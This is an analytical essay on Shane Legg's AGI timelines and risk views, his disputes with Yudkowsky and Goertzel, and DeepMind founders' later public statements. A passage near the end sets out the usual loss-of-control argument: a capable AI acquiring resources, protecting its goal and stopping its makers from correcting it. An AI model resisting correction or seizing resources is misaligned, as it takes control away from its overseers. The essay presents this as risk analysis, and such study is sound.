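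### The main date, and what it refers to

Legg has kept to the forecast he gave Patel in October 2023, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), the Google DeepMind interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry that The Decoder reported, he said minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and guessed "probably about two or so".

Legg defined AGI in 2023 in nearly the same way as he defined minimal AGI in 2025. He told Fry he set the bar there because a machine below it would fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher bar would exclude many people too. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, by his estimate of the gap between them.

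It is less clear that "roughly human level AGI" meant the same thing in 2009. His 2011 answers allowed a human-level machine to be uneven, and so did the measure of intelligence in his thesis:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V is the reward that an agent π can expect to earn in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more. Because the measure is a sum, very high scores in some environments can make up for poor scores in others. Legg told Patel that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the computer that would run the programs, and that nobody can compute K. He had therefore come to treat ordinary human abilities as the natural standard.

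Legg now proposes a test in which strengths can't make up for gaps. In the first stage, the AI has to match known typical human results on every task in a collection of perhaps thousands. In the second, a team gets a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, and may look inside the system while searching. If the team finds one, the AI fails. He rejected a rival test that he discussed with Fry, turning a small sum into a million dollars, because a trading program might pass it and be able to do nothing else.

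Minimal AGI is therefore an easier target than full AGI, but it may be harder than what Legg had in mind in 2009. Its standard could even exclude people. If there were 5,000 tasks, 99.9% of people could do each one, and failures were independent, only about 0.7% of people could do them all. Real abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but a machine could still be as capable as most people and fail.

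The grade depends on which of these meanings a reader chooses.

| Meaning of "human level" | 2025 as the most likely year | A 50% chance by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable to people overall, with large strengths and gaps | Arguably right | Arguably already met |
| Minimal AGI | Missed, by Legg's account in December 2025 | Still open |
| Full AGI | Missed | Several years too early, on Legg's present estimate |

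The middle row is the fairest because Legg publicly gave 2028 as the date for that target in 2023, before anyone could know the outcome. He also told Fry that current systems showed "a lot more than sparks" of AGI but were "not there yet".

If minimal AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, that wouldn't prove Legg's forecast wrong, because he gave it only a 50% chance by then. If it still hasn't arrived after 2036, that would be stronger evidence against his forecast, because it would fall outside the 90% range he gave in 2009, although his 2011 answers allow until 2050.

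### Keeping the date while the years pass

Each year without AGI should lower the chance of it arriving before a fixed deadline, unless other evidence raises it, so repeating 50% by 2028 is not the same as keeping a forecast unchanged. The 2009 curve, counted from 2010 as before, gives about a 49% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if there was none by October 2023. Legg said 50% that month. By December 2025 the same curve gives only 34%, and the wider curve from his 2011 answers gives 19%. Legg still said 50% then, so either he had become more optimistic or he now had an easier target in mind.

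He told Fry that he saw no fundamental obstacles and that results were improving in many of the weak areas. But in 2025 he still put near the top of his list the problem that models were poor at continual learning, or picking up new skills over a long period. This problem is closely related to the missing episodic memory of 2023. He gave the example of a new employee, who doesn't need to know everything on the first day but has to learn the job. One solution he suggested was to store new information in a separate memory and later train it into the main model. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps since late 2025, but somebody would have to run his test to find out whether any has reached minimal AGI.

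Other researchers expected slower progress, including Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reports his view that the promised "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. He and Legg therefore judged AI by a similar standard and disagreed mostly about how long the remaining problems would take to solve.

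Many people have made forecasts similar to Legg's, so a few were likely to land near the right year by luck. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. In 2009 Legg's dates were 16 and 19 years away, within that common range. In Legg's favour, he kept his date as it approached instead of pushing it back each year, and his smaller predictions give some evidence that his reasoning was sound.

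### The sceptics, and a test that would settle it

Legg's 2009 aside about sceptics makes the forecast harder to refute, because his supporters and critics could both cite the same dispute in 2028 as evidence. Some sceptics would object whatever the machines could do. In *AGI's ETA*, from NYU, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction. Legg now expects the dispute to fade. He told Fry that within some years AI will be so capable in so many ways that people will call it AGI. That wouldn't settle the forecast either, because people can start using a word more loosely even if the machines don't meet any particular standard.

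A test published before the deadline avoids most of this. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, tied its AGI estimates to an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to tell the machine from a human. The human in its version is in the top 5% and can consult experts on various topics. That standard is much higher than Legg's typical person, so the group's dates and his aren't directly comparable, but readers can tell what its forecast refers to.

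Legg's two-stage test could serve the same purpose if he specified the details. He leaves open who chooses the tasks, how many people must be able to do something before it counts as typical, and who decides whether a failure is cognitive. The result also depends on how hard the team searches for failures. An independent group could publish the tasks and human scores in advance, freeze the model so that its makers can't patch failures as they appear, and set 31 December 2028 as the deadline. Togelius could still call AGI a fiction, but it would be clear whether a machine had passed the test by Legg's date.

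## How dangerous did Legg think AGI would be, and what did he propose?

Legg considered AI the greatest threat to humanity this century, but he didn't think anybody could say how likely a disaster was. The best-known proposal for avoiding one was to design a provably safe AGI. Legg doubted that the proof would be ready before somebody built an AGI without it. He wanted a funder to back several teams and develop general safety ideas, then concentrate on making one design safe once its team was getting close to AGI.

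### The argument of the thesis

The last chapter of Legg's 2008 thesis contains his longest early argument for taking the danger seriously. He wrote that the subject was almost taboo among AI researchers, who liked to assure the public that the cleverest computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant. He therefore argued only that nobody could completely rule out superintelligent machines, without trying to prove that they would arrive or predict when.

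Legg discussed several ways to build an AGI. Somebody might find an efficient version of AIXI, though that would take a theoretical breakthrough, which nobody can predict. Researchers might simulate the brain from its basic units without first understanding how it works as a whole. To judge whether computers were fast enough, Legg multiplied the cortex's 10^14 synapses by about 100 firings a second, which gives 10^16 operations a second. The fastest machine of 2008 reached 10^15. He thought that even if his estimate was 100 times too low, a fast enough computer would be about ten years away. Programmers might also evolve an intelligence, using Legg's own measure of intelligence to decide which candidates survive, although this could need more computing power than anyone would have. Legg couldn't say that any of these approaches would work, but he thought it wasn't obvious that they would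 all fail.

Legg expected that once someone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, others would soon build a much larger and more powerful one. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine far surpassing people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Legg thought that because people dominate other species through intelligence, not size or strength, a machine that greatly exceeded human intelligence would be a source of enormous power. It could bring great wealth, or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

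From this Legg concluded that people should prepare early, since even a small chance of profound effects in the foreseeable future made preparation prudent. If people waited until intelligent machines seemed very likely to appear soon, they would have too little time to think the issues through. He pointed out that ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, and that people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries.

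This argument needs only a small probability, which suited the sceptical readers Legg had in mind. His own estimate was much higher, since he later said he had spent almost a decade expecting human-level AI in the mid-2020s. But the argument gives little guidance on how much people should do. It could justify paying a few researchers to think about the problem, or stopping AI research altogether. In the thesis, Legg asked only for serious thought. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He also hoped more people would use AIXI to study the safety of intelligent machines, as Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was already doing.

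### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals

Legg's argument about power rests on his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His formal measure weights each environment only by its simplicity, regardless of what the agent must do to earn its reward. An environment that rewards an agent for curing a simulated disease counts the same as one that rewards it for spreading the disease, if both take programs of the same length to produce. A machine with a very high score would be good at both tasks, but the score wouldn't show which it would choose to do in the real world. Legg made the same point when he discussed Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. He thought Acton was too pessimistic about people, and preferred to say that "power amplifies intention".

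One reader of Wood's account of the Halloween talk expected a superintelligent machine to see humans as its stupid parents rather than as a pest, because he had noticed that more intelligent people are normally more "good". Legg had already considered a related question in 2008, in his comments on essays Yudkowsky was publishing online. He argued that such a machine would certainly learn about human morality, because it would be surrounded by people and a lot of their behaviour can't be explained without it. But he thought the machine would find this knowledge useful whether it wanted to deliver people into paradise or eliminate them. On this view, a machine could use a very good understanding of morality to outwit people.

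Legg was less certain about the danger from a machine that only makes predictions. In the same comments, he suggested running an advanced version of context tree weighting, a known prediction method, on vast amounts of data and hardware. It could look for patterns in financial markets, for instance, and it wouldn't do anything open-ended. Another commenter objected that the system might come to treat its computer and the outside world as parts of a single computation. Legg found this plausible. He wrote that a file-compression program on an extremely big computer is still just a compression program, but that the line between that and a system that uses its surroundings as a computing resource might be very thin. If so, it would "really be bad news", because even a system without goals of its own might not be safe.

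### The Halloween scenario

Sixteen months after finishing his thesis, Legg described a more specific danger, with a date, to 50 people at Birkbeck College. The last of his 43 slides began with the advances he forecast for the early 2020s: petaflop desktops, working algorithms for deep belief networks and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. According to Wood, Legg concluded that many research groups would then be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that those with promising results would get time on exaflop supercomputers.

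The slide ended with the problem that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood reports that people working on Friendly AI didn't expect significant progress by then either.

Legg's main example of a working algorithm was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. It had learnt to play noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and Pac-Man, and to navigate mazes in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. Nobody had programmed it with good strategies for any of these, and its developers were moving on to draughts and then chess. This was good evidence that one algorithm could learn several different tasks, but the tasks were tiny compared with what people do.

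The slide, as Wood reports it, doesn't explain how promising results turn into a catastrophe. Wood himself suggested that an almost human-level program, moved from a petaflop desktop to an exaflop supercomputer, might suddenly become superintelligent and behave in completely unpredictable ways. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the assumptions. A computer a thousand times faster lets a program do the same work in a thousandth of the time. How much more intelligent the program becomes depends on how well it can use the extra speed, and in 2011 Legg acknowledged that the gains might be small. The scenario also assumes Legg's earlier point that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, since otherwise the lack of a safety theory wouldn't matter much.

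Even if nothing happened suddenly, the timing would still be a problem, because several independent groups would be getting close to AGI without knowing how to make it safe. Wood considered moving researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, but thought this would be very hard because they worked independently all over the world. He thought it reckless just to hope that AGI would take longer.

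### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg gave his only numerical estimate of the danger in the 2011 e-mail questionnaire, when the interviewer asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. He replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a million years was very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

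Legg didn't say how sure he was that the true value lay between 5% and 50%, so the two figures aren't a confidence interval like the ones in his forecasts of AGI. Still, someone who thinks the chance might be 5% or might be 50% can't also treat it as negligible or regard disaster as nearly certain. If he gave the two figures equal weight, he would have to act as if the chance were 27.5%. Even 5% is very high by the standards of any other technology. With about 7 billion people alive in 2011, a 5% chance of extinction is equivalent to 350 million expected deaths. Either figure would justify a large effort to reduce the risk. The difference between them matters more to someone deciding whether to build AGI at all, and Legg's answer doesn't help much with that decision.

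It is also unclear whether Legg's figures cover all human-level AI. The interviewer had asked about AI that was badly done, so they may apply only to that case. If there was, say, an even chance that the first human-level AI would be badly done, and a well-made one was safe, the overall risk would be between 2.5% and 25%. But Legg mentioned only "something like human level AI" in his reply, which suggests that he may have meant the overall risk. People who quote the figures usually leave out the question, so their readers can't see this ambiguity. Legg also gave no estimate beyond the first year, so the total risk from AI could be higher than either figure.

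A reader of the interview doubted that extinction was likely. He argued that almost any intelligent machine would see some value in history and would therefore keep some people alive. But he expected those people to dwindle to a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem, so he disagreed with Legg mostly about whether anyone would survive.

Legg thought it quite unlikely that AI would cause prolonged suffering, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently", and he didn't expect anyone to design one to maximise suffering. He named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. The interviewer had asked him to assume that nobody did anything to reduce the risks, so his ranking doesn't account for efforts to prevent a disaster.

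### Who would take the first steps beyond human level

When the interviewer asked whether a human-level machine would quickly turn itself into a superintelligence, Legg said its builders, who understood how it worked, would more likely be the ones to scale it up to something significantly superhuman. The machine would then probably begin to improve itself. He had described the same order of events in his thesis, where people build a larger machine before Good's intelligence explosion begins.

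He wouldn't guess how fast the self-improvement would go. It could be very fast, or it could be impossible because even a theoretically optimal algorithm might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power. If people have to do the first part of the scaling, they have a chance to stop and examine the machine before making it more powerful. But if a machine could go from human level to far beyond it within hours, they would have to get everything right before switching it on.

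Legg worried that competition might keep people from using that chance. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but called greater awareness a "double edged sword" because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could lead to an arms race. He said the problem needed much more money, but doubted that money alone would help much and thought it might make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, and expected the serious study of AGI risks to remain fringe until people believed that human-level AGI could arrive in their lifetimes.

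In 2008 Legg wrote that most of the AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. His answers together imply that researchers would ignore the danger until AGI looked close, and that by then their employers might be too frightened of each other to slow down. Legg didn't say how the world could get from the first stage to the second without an arms race.

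### The dispute over provable safety

Legg had been criticising the idea of provably Friendly AI since at least 2006. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) cites two pieces he wrote in 2006 in arguing that "Friendliness" is harder to formalise than it might seem. To prove that a machine will be good for people, someone must first define what is good for people precisely enough for a proof, and moral philosophers have long struggled to do that.

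Legg also tried to show that no such proof was possible. Artir (2016), in *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*, a blog post by a sympathetic reader, recalls that Legg thought he had a sketch of a proof but that it turned out not to be solid. A commenter on the post summarised the idea. To prove that an AI is both powerful and safe, one must first prove that it is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules that out. (Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.)

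A related result in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) did hold up. Legg showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms runs into Gödel incompleteness. He thought this limited what mathematics could establish about "intelligent systems in general", and he included the result in his thesis.

Legg's theorem doesn't show that Friendly AI is impossible, though. The commenter on Artir's post pointed out that a mathematician could assume that a machine is powerful and then prove that, if so, it is safe. The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. It also covers predictors that can handle every computable sequence up to some level of complexity, including sequences that take an enormous amount of computing to produce. Legg noted in the thesis that many of these theoretical problems disappear if there is even a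 weak limit on the sequences' computing time. A useful AGI would need to predict only sequences within such a limit.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a recent argument of this type in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. But the theorem allows proofs about particular programs, and supporters of the Friendly AI programme wanted to design one particular system so that they could prove things about it. The stronger objections are practical. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later critic of the institute argued that any AGI people could build would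 have to stray far from the mathematical ideal, and that the proof might contain a mistake.

By 2008 Legg was relying on practical objections too. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that he didn't yet know how to build an AGI safely and had to stop trying until he did. Legg replied in the comments that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky meant to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for it would be unlikely to build one first.

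Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI was AGI research that left out designs known to be unstable, rather than an extra problem to solve before AGI. He said, "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He had already found some basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers" and that other AGI researchers wanted to ignore. Legg wasn't persuaded. He saw Yudkowsky's group as one small team among many around the world, working on a harder version of the problem and allowing itself fewer methods. If it didn't build AGI first, Legg wrote, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

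Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought there was no point in being first without knowing that the result would be good. Legg replied that he would rather somebody launched a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter. With "only probably kill us", Legg was comparing two possible machines, not estimating that the chance of AGI killing everyone was above 50%.

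A calculation with invented numbers shows what Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Suppose that an AGI built with no thought for safety has a 1% chance of turning out well. If a careful group has a chance p of finishing first, and its own AGI has a chance s of turning out well, the overall chance of a good outcome is

p × s + (1 − p) × 0.01

Suppose a group that insists on a proof has a 2% chance of finishing first, and its AGI would then have a 90% chance of turning out well. If any other group finishes first, that chance is 1%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then about 2.8%. A group that does without a proof and makes its design as safe as it can might have a 20% chance of finishing first. If its AGI has a 20% chance of turning out well, the overall chance rises to 4.8%. If its safety work achieves nothing, its AGI has the same 1% chance as everyone else's, and the overall chance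 falls to 1%. The two strategies are about equally good when the second group's AGI has a 10% chance of turning out well.

So the dispute depended largely on whether partial safety work has any value. Legg thought it did. Yudkowsky thought a design that left even one of the problems he considered basic unsolved would kill everyone, however careful its makers were about the rest. Neither could test this in 2008, because nobody had an AGI design to examine.

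Nesov's view turned out to be closer to Legg's than it had first sounded. He said that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success would be worth trying if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay agreed that reducing precautions can make sense when a rival is more reckless, but warned that people go wrong when they apply this argument in a biased way. This is a fair worry about Legg's position, because any group can tell itself that its competitors care less about safety, and if every group does so, they will all reduce their precautions.

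### Several teams with one backer

Legg turned his criticism into a proposal in August 2009, in a blog post called *Funding safe AGI*. He had the impression that the Singularity Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any hope of being safe. He compared this approach to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

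He suggested that the institute act more like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. In the background, it would develop general ideas about AGI safety. When a team started to make serious progress, the institute would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

This follows from what he had told Yudkowsky. If the first powerful AGI is the one that matters, a safety organisation needs to be involved with whichever team builds it, and backing more teams makes that more likely. Only one team can finish first, so the teams' chances add up. If each of ten teams had a 5% chance, an organisation that backed all ten would have a 50% chance of backing the winner. The plan also lets the safety researchers work on a real design, so they would be less likely to miss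 something important.

The proposal has drawbacks that the best-known passage of the post doesn't address. Funding ten AGI teams would probably bring AGI forward, leaving less time for background work on safety. The backer would judge teams by their progress towards AGI, which would favour a fast team over a careful one. It would also have to recognise serious progress and have enough control over the team to make it change course. It could threaten to withdraw its money, but a team with a nearly finished AGI would have no trouble finding another investor. The plan would also do nothing about teams outside the portfolio, which in this example still have a 50% chance of finishing first.

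### Would the safety work come too late?

The more serious doubt about the plan is that it leaves most of the safety work until late. Dirk Bruere, one of Wood's readers, thought people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, "In other words, possibly too late." Some of Legg's own statements support this objection. He told Despres that the risks of advanced AI would start to become practically important after machines had passed human level, but in 2011 he allowed that the chance of extinction within about a year of that point might be as high as 50%. If both answers were right, people might have only months to deal with the risks.

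The thesis contradicts the 2009 plan less directly than it first seems to. Legg wrote in the thesis that it would be too late to start when intelligent machines looked imminent, but he was talking mainly about the long public discussion of social and ethical questions, which a society can have without knowing how the machines will work. Engineers need to know much more to make a particular machine safe, and the plan did include some safety research from the start.

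In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before they tried to solve AGI. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so they couldn't properly say what they were supposed to be making safe. He accepted that some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but thought an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

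One reader replied that understanding AGI isn't the same as trying to build it, so researchers could study the range of possible designs, find a safe subset, and only then start building within it. That would be the right order if it were possible, but it requires people to describe designs that nobody has invented. The deep learning systems that came later would have been hard to analyse in 2011. Still, Legg's own work shows that abstract analysis can be useful. He had used AIXI, which nobody can build, to show that intelligence can be defined without mentioning good goals, and that is useful to know about every AGI design.

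Yudkowsky's remark that doing the right thing isn't a module is a harder objection to answer. If he was right, a team on the verge of AGI might already have made choices that safety researchers arriving then could identify but not correct without starting again. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he didn't expect this to change. His strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems in advance. Legg's plan is better than Yudkowsky's only if researchers can make most designs much safer once they can see how the designs work.

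Ben Goertzel, who had employed Legg and had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, thought that people around the institute exaggerated the danger in the first place. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He rejected the further claim, which he called the "Scary Idea", that an AGI without a proof of safety was highly likely to do so. He couldn't find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from what its supporters had told him:

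- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- An AGI that reached a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, in what they called a "hard takeoff", and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff would very probably end badly unless the AGI was provably Friendly from the start.

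Goertzel found the point about random minds reasonably plausible but the others much less so. Human values had changed repeatedly over time and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGI for mass destruction. He also considered the harm of delay, since people were dying every day of diseases that an AGI might help to cure.

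Goertzel's first objection applies less to Legg than to the institute. Engineers don't pick minds at random, but Legg's argument doesn't assume they do, and his estimate of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is well below the institute's "highly likely". Goertzel gave no probability, so the size of his disagreement with Legg is unknown. His point about gradual progress supports Legg's plan, because a team that approaches human level slowly will have more warning and more time to work on safety.

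Legg and Goertzel also largely agreed about what to do. Goertzel doubted that provable safety was feasible. A proof about a real machine would depend on the laws of physics, which scientists might revise, and he suspected that any general intelligence with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. People could then use the resulting theory to decide whether to go further, pause, or build a limited AGI to watch over the others. Legg similarly thought safety research needed a real design to work on, but Goertzel was more explicit that the experiments might lead people to stop.

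Both proposals assume that people will be able to act on what they learn. Goertzel and Pitt later gave reasons to doubt this. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would make it obvious to the public and to politicians that human-level AGI was within reach. Some countries might then ban further work, but others would carry on for the benefits, and treaties would take much longer to negotiate than the technology would take to develop. This is similar to the arms race Legg feared, and it is a serious problem for his plan in particular, because he wanted a team to turn to safety just when its progress would give everyone else the strongest reason to hurry.

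## What did the founders say about existential risk after Google bought DeepMind?

DeepMind's founders said less in public about human extinction after Google bought the company in 2014, and what they did say was more reassuring. Legg turned down an interview on the subject, then signed a short essay with Hassabis and Suleyman in which they took safety seriously but said human-level AI was a long way off. In June 2015 Suleyman told a London audience that existential risk had become a distraction. Over the next two years he gave three reasons for not dwelling on it: engineers would keep AI under control, general AI was decades away, and the debate was drawing attention away from more urgent problems.

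### Legg stops commenting

After the sale, the interviewer who had sent Legg the 2011 questionnaire asked him for a follow-up. Legg replied that DeepMind wasn't doing any media at the time, so he couldn't comment further. The interviewer published his questions anyway, in case Legg could answer them later. He had asked whether Legg's opinion of the risks had changed since 2011, how far people at DeepMind and Google agreed with MIRI, and whether Google would create an AGI.

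Legg's refusal isn't a sign that he had changed his mind, since a company with a new owner has obvious reasons to keep its staff away from reporters. But it leaves a gap in the record of his views at a time when his earlier warning had become relevant to his own work. In his Halloween scenario of 2009, the danger began when promising AGI groups got time on the largest computers, and he now worked for a company that could provide them.

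DeepMind soon broke its silence. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* drew on a magazine profile of Hassabis and linked the ethics board to the dangers of AI. Hassabis and Suleyman now made most of the public statements.

### The essay for Edge

For its annual question in 2015, the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In a joint answer, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that they had been saying for years that AI was making rapid progress, and that its safety and ethics were "an important topic we should all be thinking about very seriously".

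The founders thought some people were too optimistic in predicting that human-level AI might be "just around the corner". "It's not," they wrote. Doomsday images had also become common in the media, which they blamed partly on Hollywood, but they thought the reality was "not so extreme". Solving the many hard technical problems that remained would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power and ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. They thought this delay would at least give researchers time to work on safety and ethics.

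Legg's 2009 forecast was also based on computing power, machine learning and neuroscience, but the timing is harder to match. A generation usually means 20 to 30 years, whereas at the start of 2015 Legg's most likely year for AGI was ten years away and his mean was 13 years away. The table shows the probabilities Legg would have given to a wait that long, using the two curves reconstructed earlier and assuming that AGI hadn't arrived by January 2015.

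| Further wait from January 2015 | Chance on Legg's 2009 curve | Chance on his 2011 answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | About 13% | About 31% |
| More than 30 years | About 2% | About 15% |

So Legg would have considered a full generation possible but unlikely. The essay can be read as consistent with his forecast. Ten years isn't "just around the corner", and "a generation of talented researchers" may refer to a group of people rather than a length of time. Someone who joined the field in 2015 could help build an AGI in 2028 and still have most of their career left.

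That reading is a little strained, because the founders added that their view would probably disappoint "the most optimistic observers". Few readers would have guessed that Legg had named 2025 as the most likely year. There is no sign that he became more pessimistic, even for a while, since he repeated his date at the end of 2011 and defended it again in 2023. It seems more likely that the three founders had different expectations and chose a phrase they could all accept.

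The founders' joint essay differs more from Legg's earlier views on danger than from his predictions of when AGI would arrive. In 2011 he had called AI his number one risk for the century, but the essay doesn't mention extinction or give any probability of disaster. The founders also sounded more hopeful about what a delay would achieve, though extra years help only if enough people spend them on safety. Legg's Halloween slide had assumed that AGI would get close in the early 2020s with no practical theory of how to make it safe.

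The founders ended by quoting Alan Turing's remark that "We can only see a short distance ahead", which is a reason to doubt any estimate of a generation, including theirs. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June 2026, Hassabis said he expected people to look back in ten years and realise that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The school summarised his view of when AGI would come as "just around the corner", the phrase that he and his colleagues had rejected in 2015.

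### One talk in London

Suleyman's best-known remarks come from one talk in June 2015, though reporters described the occasion differently. Mizroch, in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, mentioned only a machine learning event in London the previous Friday. Business Insider called it Bloomberg's AI2015 conference, and eTeknix's *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering* (2015) placed Mizroch's quotations there. Housley (2015), another speaker, had announced the event under its proper name a few days earlier, in *Machine Intelligence 2015 hosted by Playfair Capital at Bloomberg*. The investment firm Playfair Capital organised the event, and Bloomberg hosted it on Friday 5 June.

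The organisers had set aside the afternoon for business uses of AI and its effects on society, "from technological unemployment to singularity". The Kurzweil Library's *Artificial Intelligence Showcase* (2015) lists Jaan Tallinn among the speakers. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which works on similar dangers. Suleyman complained about the Terminator and other film robots on a programme that also included people who had studied the danger seriously.

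Suleyman's exact words are less certain than the date. Both main reports attribute to him the line that AI's success has become the new complaint, which the Edge essay credits to Peter Norvig. The narrative "has shifted" in one report and "has changed" in the other, so at least one reporter did not record his exact wording. The central passage on existential risk comes only from Mizroch's notes.

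According to those notes, Suleyman said existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He said DeepMind thought of AI as a "hugely powerful tool that we control and that we direct", whose capabilities people limit as they do with washing machines and tractors. He used the word "preposterous" about talk of consciousness and robot rights, not about the fear of extinction.

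### Can people control AI like a tractor?

The comparison with household and farm machines suited most of the AI of 2015. A program that labels photographs, for example, runs only when somebody uses it. But learning programs such as DeepMind's Atari player already developed much of their behaviour during training, whereas a washing machine's designer decides everything it does.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for how people could lose control of a more capable system. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas found when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it will probably have reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect its goal from changes, because these help with almost any goal. If it can also improve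 itself, it may become far more intelligent than its makers. By the time they notice that its goal is wrong, it may be able to stop them from correcting it.

Several of these steps are open to dispute, but none could apply to a tractor, which has no goal and can't foresee that the driver is about to turn the engine off. Suleyman's comparison therefore assumes that future AI will lack the features that make people worry about it. That might turn out to be true, but he needed an argument for it, and the press reports don't contain one. Business Insider reported him as explaining that engineers build AI with limits and controls that stop it doing harm, but the article doesn't describe any of them.

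He may have meant the comparison as a design policy, in which a company builds only narrow tools and leaves out anything that makes its own plans. This would be a reasonable way to reduce the risk, although Legg had doubted in 2008 that even a pure prediction program would remain a harmless tool on a big enough computer. It would have been an odd policy for DeepMind, which its founders had set up to develop AGI. In 2016 Suleyman was still repeating its mission to "solve intelligence".

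Google's own research suggests that controlling AI was an unsolved problem, unlike switching off a washing machine. A year after the London talk, an opinion piece in Fortune (2016) described research by Google and other companies into how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system. The piece also took doomsday scenarios more seriously than Suleyman had, calling them "worth thoughtful consideration". Suleyman later became less confident that people could control AI. By 2023 he was calling the containment of AI the central challenge of the next several decades, according to Herrick (2023), and in December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) that it was "very uncertain" how people would contain a superintelligence.

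### Was general AI too far away to matter?

At the Disrupt London conference on 5 December 2016, Suleyman gave his clearest estimate of how far away general AI was. He thought it might be 20 years away or more, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016). He said that by 20 years or decades he meant "so far out, we can't really measure it". He added that it wouldn't look much like the AI in films, at least judging by what DeepMind was building. According to Vanian in Fortune (2016), he had also told a San Francisco audience in October that AI was still decades from replacing people at work on a large scale.

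The systems of the time gave his view some support. DeepMind's Atari program couldn't carry knowledge from one game to the next, though Mizroch had written that it could. That kind of transfer, which Legg had named as a sign that human-level AI was getting close, was still years off.

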